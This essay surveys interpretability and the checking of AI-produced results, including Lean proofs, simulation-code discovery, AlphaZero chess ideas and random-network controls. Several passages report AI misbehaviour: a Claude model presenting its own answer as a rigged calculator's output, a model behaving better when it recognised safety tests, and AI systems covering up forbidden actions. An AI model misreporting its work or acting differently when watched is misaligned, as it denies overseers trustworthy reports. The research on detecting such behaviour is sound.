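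The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but earlier instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. Neither word names a number, so the edit must have worked through something closer to what the model expected.

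In a test of the kind of calculation that scientists delegate to these models, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the calculator had produced it. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that number. An attribution graph, made with a different method, supported this. Features for an answer ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for the calculator's 92. The model gave the right answer but misreported its source, so its report would not have helped a scientist check a faulty instrument.

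Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test with slower methods. That seems right, because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model and may infer something from the activations that the original model never used, much as a probe can. The pregnant woman's case would be a good test of the explanations. If Lindsey and colleagues' graph is correct, an explanation should mention pre-eclampsia before the model asks about her sight, and changing pre-eclampsia to a gallbladder disorder should change the question.

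## Proofs, simulation code and chess: what people can learn from a model's results

People can sometimes check a model's result without trusting its written reasons or examining its activations. Mathematical proofs are the best example, because anyone who accepts each step has to accept the conclusion. But a proof does not record how its author found it, and a reader can check every step without seeing why the theorem is true.

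The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². One proof uses induction. The rule holds for n = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)², so the rule holds for every n. Another proof arranges 16 dots in a 4-by-4 square and splits them into a corner dot and nested L-shapes of 3, 5 and 7 dots. Both proofs are valid, but many people would say that only the second explains the result. A reader can't tell from either proof whether its author noticed the pattern in a list of sums or read it in a book.

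### Checking 17 million lines

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which connects the whole numbers to the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = product over all primes p of 1 / (1 − 1/pˢ).

Both expressions work when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

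Alpöge published no conventional paper. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, without a single comment. The code contains roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas, which are smaller results proved along the way. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches them to the checks that followed:

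| Question | How people checked |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | They read the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's community library |
| Does the code compile? | Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and others compiled it independently |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's own version |
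| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof |

The first and third questions matter because a proof of the wrong statement doesn't establish the intended theorem. If someone had redefined ζ as a function that is never zero, the theorem would have been trivially true. People had to read only the short statement and the definitions behind it, because the computers checked everything else.

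These checks apply only to the code, not to any prose published with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids with friction. They showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. So anyone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true is reading a different argument from the one the computer checked. Claude's explanation that it added by carrying the 1 was misleading in a similar way.

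A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

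### Where the idea came from

A four-page note that Alpöge published with the code describes some of the proof's ancestry. It descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method counts the points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them, and zero to a high order. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, where a zero of order m counts m times, so

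number of points ≤ d / m.

If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and a zero of order 20 at every point, there are at most 50 points. The order of a zero has no obvious counterpart for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it through a long chain of theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetrical functions from one group of symmetries to another.

Mathematicians can now see which earlier work the idea builds on, but they still don't know what led Claude to it. Claude may have adapted a similar construction from its training data, or tried many constructions and kept the one that worked. The Lean code would be the same either way. An attribution graph could in principle help, but the one for 36 + 59 explains a single token, whereas Alpöge's timeline for the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

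The amount of human guidance also varies. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A conversation with an expert at least records which suggestions came from the person, but after a single prompt the only record of how the model reached its result is the model's own text, which may not be faithful to the process.

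### What a shorter proof adds

Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need nearly 17 years to read the first version and about 26 days to read the second.

Whether that person would understand the shorter proof depends on how Claude shortened it. If one general lemma replaces hundreds of special cases, the reader learns what the cases have in common. A Lean command that tells the computer to search for a step by itself can also replace many lines with one, but it hides the details, so a lower line count doesn't show which kind of change Claude made.

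Shortening a proof can also work like ablation in a neural network. If someone deletes a lemma and the rest still compiles, the proof didn't need it. The remaining lemmas are enough to prove the theorem, although a quite different set might be too. The short version is probably a worse record of how Claude found the proof, because it leaves out the detours.

Shortly after the release, nobody could explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. He expects others to simplify the argument greatly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

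### A proof that people can explain

Mathematicians understand some other AI-assisted proofs much better. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three results from the same day by how "digested" they were (Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Tao put a human-readable proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu first and the Riemann proof last. The top-ranked proof was made with heavy AI assistance and also checked in Lean. It proves that a smooth flow under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can "blow up", meaning that its swirling becomes infinitely fast in a finite time.

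A simpler example of blowup is a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it starts at 1, it reaches 2 after half a second and 10 after 0.9 seconds, and it becomes infinite after one second.

In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had already proved that blowup occurs when a smooth outside force also acts on the fluid. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao by telephone, and Tao (2026) described the strategy on Mastodon. The proof constructs the flow in stages, each adding small, localised ripples. The larger motion makes the ripples grow exponentially but is barely affected by them. Just before the blowup, the ripples come to dominate the flow, and the next stage can begin.

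Tao's account gives other mathematicians an idea they can examine and perhaps use elsewhere, but much of it came from people. Tao (2026) notes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that the work builds on earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed this approach. Alpöge and Buckmaster also spent several weeks reworking the arguments, which contained significant AI input, into an acceptable form.

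### Whether solving problems is the goal

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

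Tao (2026), one of the signatories, had used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example on 3 September. People already simulate fluids well enough to forecast the weather, and a theorem about blowup would not radically change how they run these simulations. The problem's main value was therefore in the methods mathematicians would develop while working on it. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

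This argument seems weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because thousands of published results assume it. Once it was proved, those that needed nothing else became theorems, even though nobody understood the proof. One example is Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. It states that for every whole number n above 5,040,

sum of the divisors of n < 1.781 × n × ln(ln n),

where 1.781 is a rounded constant. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878. Lean users have already combined the new proof with an existing one to obtain this inequality, and anyone can use it without knowing what a theta lift is.

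A proof can also contribute to understanding later, once people have studied it. Torres notes that the number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what the new ideas in the Riemann proof could lead to. The medallists worry partly about whether anyone will do that work if the credit and attention go to the first solution. The Euler proof is encouraging because a human-readable version came out about ten weeks after the September result, though the people who wrote it already knew the method well.

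In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. Buckmaster had compared the situation to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue. The comparison has limits, because the purpose of a chess game is to win, whereas mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true.

*An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) invites people to use AI to explore recent arguments that rule out Siegel zeros, which would be exceptions to a generalised Riemann hypothesis. The challenge applies these arguments to an older question, whether a list of nine special negative numbers has a tenth member. Mathematicians settled that question decades ago, so the main gain left is a better understanding of the arguments.

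### Scientific models written as code

A language model can also write a scientific model for people to read. In *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) describe a three-step programme of constraining, building and interpreting models. All three also worked on *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026), which describes ModelSMC. This method searches for whole simulation programs, which can be hundreds of lines long, whereas symbolic regression usually finds short formulas.

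The method keeps a population of candidate programs and repeats three steps. First, it drops programs that explain the data poorly and copies those that explain them well, if a few programs have come to dominate the scores. Next, it leaves some programs unchanged and asks a language model to rewrite the others, using their earlier versions and feedback on their performance. Finally, it scores each program by

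p(data | program) = average of p(data | program, settings) over all plausible settings.

The settings are the unknown numbers in a program, such as how quickly a hormone breaks down. Averaging over their possible values gives little weight to a program that fits the data at only a few of them. Suppose program A has two equally plausible settings, which give the data probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and program B has four, which give probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. B has the best single fit, but A gets twice the weight because its average is 0.5 and B's is 0.25.

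To test this selection process, Wahl and colleagues replaced the language model with random choices from 20 known candidates. The correct one grew to as much as 80% of the population. The method can therefore recognise the correct model if it is among the candidates proposed.

They then took a published simulation of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced the part for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to restore the missing mechanism from 40 measurements of potassium and aldosterone, taken at five times on each of four diets. In every run, it put most of the weight on a narrow family of feedback mechanisms that closely resembled the original.

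Wahl and colleagues conclude that the data were enough to rule out broad classes of alternatives. But the method can only evaluate alternatives that the language model proposes, which makes this conclusion less certain. The original simulation dates from 2022, so the language model may have read about it and proposed little else. The researchers acknowledge that discovery depends on the quality of the proposals, and leave open whether such systems find new mechanisms or mainly rediscover known ones.

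Their other real example was a standard model of how a neuron produces electrical spikes, in which charged atoms flow through channels in the cell's membrane. Given recordings from ten real neurons, ModelSMC searched for channels that the standard model lacked. A slow potassium current called the M-type ranked first in nine of ten runs. It helped the simulated neuron reproduce the recorded changes in spike rate while a neuron is active. It was often paired with a second channel, but several different ones fitted about equally well.

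A biologist can use this uncertainty to choose the next experiment, and revealing it is the main advantage of keeping many programs. A version that revised just one program at a time had a better median fit on all three of the team's tasks, which also included a simulated epidemic, but it could not show which other explanations remained plausible.

Anyone who knows the programming language can follow how such a program turns its inputs into a prediction. The program also contains a causal claim, that a particular channel slows the spikes, which biologists can test by blocking the channel with a drug. But how the language model arrived at the program remains as obscure as how Claude arrives at a proof. The population of programs is hard to interpret too. The neuron runs produced 1,445 programs, and the team used a language model to describe a sample of them and sort them all into 11 types.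 No established method exists for measuring how similar two programs are. The scores are also approximate, because they come from another neural network.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess network, learned by playing against itself. It returns only moves and evaluations, with no proof or program for people to study. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to find ideas inside it that strong players did not already have, and to teach those ideas to them.

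They represented each idea as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along a worse one, and looked for a direction that satisfied

v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the worse line)

in many positions, using as few of the activations as possible. As an invented example, let v be (1, 0, −1). If the activations are (3, 1, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 4, 3) in the worse one, the two results are 2 and −1, so this pair satisfies the condition.

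Many such directions would be familiar to any good player or impossible to teach, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a direction was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than the same number of patterns from human games. To test whether the idea could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the idea if this student then agreed with the full version more often on new positions.

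Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same ideas. All four scored higher the second time. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, adds that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding, though it was hard to tell how complete.

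The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or easier puzzles. The correct answers were AlphaZero's own moves, so a higher score shows that a player predicts AlphaZero better. It doesn't necessarily show that the player knows why the moves work or would win more games. Because the grandmasters learned from examples instead of verbal explanations, they may have picked up a heuristic that they cannot fully describe.

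Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they could not fully explain to their colleagues. A similar approach might still work in a few fields. For example, researchers could show forecasters storms that strongly activate one feature of a weather model, then ask them which of several new storms will strengthen. Unlike in the chess study, the researchers could check the answers against what the real storms did.

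### Physics that no physicist understands

According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, a specialist in AI for physics, expects computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because he thinks the point of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he argues that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks.

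A recent test of AI in physics suggests that this can work on a small scale. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes how Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru collected 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju and his colleagues gave it the human solutions, it found subtle errors in them, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist who had written one of the faulty answers, now uses Astra to check his old papers, about one a day. An error in one step of a calculation is a chunk that a physicist can manage. But people had already solved these problems, so they knew the concepts.

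Dividing a proof into small chunks may not be enough to make it understandable. The Riemann proof's 819,000 theorems and lemmas averaged only about 21 lines each, and people still could not explain the proof as a whole. To help people understand a proof, a tool would have to identify a few large steps and the purpose of each, as Tao did when he described how ripples in a fluid grow and take over.

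Physics also lacks an equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a theory is true of the world. A computer can check that a prediction follows from the theory's equations, but only observations can show whether the equations describe nature. If nobody understood the theory, physicists would struggle to judge under which untested conditions it might fail, and so which experiment to do next.

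## Untrained networks: a control for methods of explanation

Researchers can test a method of explanation by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which removes everything the network learned, and repeating the analysis. If the method still produces a plausible explanation, a similar explanation of the trained network is poor evidence that the network learned what the explanation describes. Simon and Zou's autoencoders for the protein model ESM-2 passed this test, but other methods have failed it.

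### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found points in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. Standard analyses at the time often did not correct for the number of points they tested. Without that correction, an analysis that tests 10,000 points and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time will find about 500 false positives in pure noise.

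In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem that is harder to fix. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some patterns of activation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this from the activations with some success. Correcting for the number of tests deals with chance correlations, but a probe on a random network can also succeed because random weights do not erase the input. "Wonderful" and "terrible" enter the network as different lists of numbers and remain different after passing through random layers.

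Méloux and colleagues collected similar failures for most of the main methods. Saliency maps, like those DeGrave and colleagues drew for chest X-rays, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. Exhaustive searches of small networks find many incompatible circuits, even when the weights are random. Causal abstraction looks for parts of a network that behave like the steps of a proposed algorithm. Another group proved that existing versions of this method can in general produce explanations for random networks. Using interventions instead of correlations therefore does not by itself avoid the problem.

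### Comparing a probe with random copies

The usual way to judge a probe is to compare it with guessing. Méloux and colleagues instead compare it with probes trained on N random copies of the same network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + N).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, p is 4/101 (about 0.04), so a score this high would be fairly unlikely if training had added nothing. The smallest possible p is 1/101 with 100 copies and 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20.

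They compared trained models with random copies on three tasks, using 100 copies for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was clearly better than the random copies. On identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers clearly beat the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. Here the random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random layers.

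BERT may still learn whether a review is positive, despite these results. Its later layers scored further above the random copies than its earlier layers did, and a larger test might have found a clear difference. The comparison with random copies measures what the layers add to information already in the input, whereas a comparison with guessing counts both together.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

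Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was |
| Random | Replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each table of weights |
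| Random except embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained embeddings |
| Before training | Used the weights the model started with |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared |

An autoencoder for a large model has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature from texts that activate it. They then give the model other texts with some tokens marked, and it uses the description to predict whether the feature was active on those tokens. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder this way, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

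In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random versions roughly as well as those of the trained one. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, so the scores seem to distinguish trained from random models less well as models grow. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results.

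Examples from the random versions suggest why they scored so well. One feature was active on the word "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the language model wrongly described it as being about people or things with authority. A random network processes a given word in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and such features are usually easy to describe. The noise control supports this explanation, because the scores fell sharply when words no longer had consistent embeddings.

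A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, the team calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random versions it was generally lower and did not show this growth. High entropy alone is not a good sign, since the noise control had it too. But only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

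Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score is weak evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained models, though they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real. Comparing features with expert labels, as the protein studies did, is probably a stricter test. There are only 20 common amino acids, so a feature that detects just one of them could hardly match a binding site. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

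### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even when a network has learned its task, two or more explanations may fit the available test results equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

Méloux and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X. Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by keeping some components and setting the others to 0. These are the outputs of the full network and of three possible circuits:

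| Test | Full network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, with A forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, with B forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows correspond to the usual test of circuit faithfulness, and all three circuits pass it. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because A and B are interchangeable. In the other four rows, a component takes the value it would have for the other input, as in activation patching. Only the circuit with both components matches the full network in every row.

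In this example, the researchers knew which interventions would separate the circuits. In a large network, a backup component may take over only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. This redundancy is one reason the effects of patching are often not additive. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the circuits that the tests cannot separate instead of choosing one.

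### When a useful explanation is enough

One reply is that people often need an explanation that works, even if it isn't the only correct one. Knowing about either A or B is enough to predict the tiny network's output. But switching the output off requires knowing about both, because removing only one leaves the output unchanged. How much non-identifiability matters therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

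Méloux and colleagues largely agree, and say that no single description of a network is correct for every purpose. They ask researchers to choose their questions openly and then measure

error of an explanation = average difference between its answers and the network's.

If the questions are the first two rows of the table, all three circuits have an error of 0. With all six rows, A alone and B alone each have an error of 2/6, and only the full circuit has an error of 0. People can disagree about which questions to ask, but once they choose, each circuit's error is fixed.

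A useful explanation still needs a control. For instance, if steering a model in one direction improves its behaviour, researchers should check whether steering it by the same amount in a random direction does too. In some scientific work, the control can come from outside the network. Goodfire's analysis of Pleiades suggested that DNA fragment length could reveal Alzheimer's disease. Tests on patients can show whether it does, even if several explanations of the network fit equally well.

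### Three levels of causal claim

Researchers also get into trouble by claiming more than their method can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | Methods that reach it |
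|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusal? | Probes, sparse autoencoders, automated descriptions |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Patching, ablation, steering |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this particular harmful request. Would a certain change have made it refuse? | Rerunning the same prompt with that change |

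Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. For example, a probe can predict refusal even if the model does not use the information the probe finds. If patching a layer changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but other parts of the model may affect it too, and the effect may disappear on a new kind of prompt. Joshi and colleagues cite cases of both kinds, including accurate probes where steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

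Researchers can rerun a prompt with a single activation changed to see how that change affects the model's output on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues are more concerned about changes that nobody has tried. They consider counterfactual claims about those changes largely unverifiable without further controlled data.

The differences researchers can detect also depend on what they can do to the network. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and the difference appears only when someone brings a magnet near them.

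### Checking one claim

MacMillan and Ouellette's work on the weather model GraphCast provides a good claim to check. They found that feature 3243 matched tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, and that multiplying its strength made Hurricane Ida stronger or weaker in the forecast. Suppose the claim is that this feature represents tropical cyclones and affects how strong GraphCast makes them. The first half is about association and the second about intervention. A researcher could check it in four ways:

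| Check | What to do | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Train an autoencoder on each of 20 random copies of GraphCast and find its best cyclone feature | Some of these features match cyclones as well as 3243 does |
| Rival hypothesis | Test the feature on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure | The feature is just as active there, so it may represent low pressure in general |
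| Fresh inputs | Predict the effect in advance for storms that played no part in finding the feature | The effect appears for Ida but not for the others |
| Uncertainty | Retrain the autoencoder from different random starts and repeat the test on many storms | The results vary too much to support the claim |

The random copies matter because GraphCast receives wind and pressure as inputs, so even a random network might pass on a cyclone's pattern, just as random language models pass on words. If none of the 20 copies reached 0.48, p would be 1/21, or about 0.048. If one did, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095, which is weak evidence. Each copy's autoencoder would have as many features as the original's, so the comparison also accounts for the luck of picking the best of 4,096 features.

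This control doesn't work for the second half of the claim, because a random copy produces no sensible forecast to alter. A better control would multiply other features active in the same storm by the same factors. If those strengthened the winds as much, feature 3243 would not be special.

The five autoencoders that Liu, Li and colleagues trained on the same layer gave noticeably different scores, so a single score of 0.48 looks more precise than it is.

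Even if the claim passed all four checks, other features might affect cyclones just as much. Fully randomising a model of this size takes a lot of computation, since it requires training new autoencoders. Méloux and colleagues list less demanding controls, such as shuffling the labels or randomising one block of layers. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

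Two leading teams no longer mainly aim to explain neural networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measure progress on a related task with a checkable result.

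One reason was that they were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away, and networks often compensated when researchers removed a component, which made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. At the same time, models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception.

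Nanda and colleagues' own work on autoencoders shows why they wanted checkable tasks. They spent much of 2024 on these tools, partly on improving how accurately sparse features could reconstruct activations, but they say they learned far more by testing what the features were good for. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

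Nanda and colleagues take their main example of the new approach from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on some safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that such a change is not just a side effect of steering.

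Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in December 2026, mostly because of urgent needs. Lindsey writes that people may become less able to catch problems by reading models' output, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

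Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving tractable. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such translations to find cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

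### The case for continuing

Neither team has shown that a complete explanation is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call it "one bet among several" and say it might work with more time and investment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list the pragmatic and the ambitious approach among six current research directions. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

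One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers rarely make major discoveries by working backwards from a practical goal. Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since a field can support some people who pursue deep questions even if most do not.

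Cammarata now thinks the outlook is far better than he had feared, because most neurons seem understandable. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviour in a model. If neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought, a fuller account of how models work may be more achievable than it seemed in 2025. But neuron labels still need the same controls as feature labels.

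The laboratories' reasons mostly concern the safety of AI systems, often within a year or two, so they have limited relevance to what a biologist or physicist should do. Nanda and colleagues say that their advice about choosing practical goals matters less for people seeking a scientific understanding of networks, but that testing insights on objective tasks is still vital. Such tests are easier to design for safety work. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. A biologist looking for an unknown mechanism in a protein model has no known answer to check against, so must rely more on random networks, rival hypotheses and new laboratory experiments.
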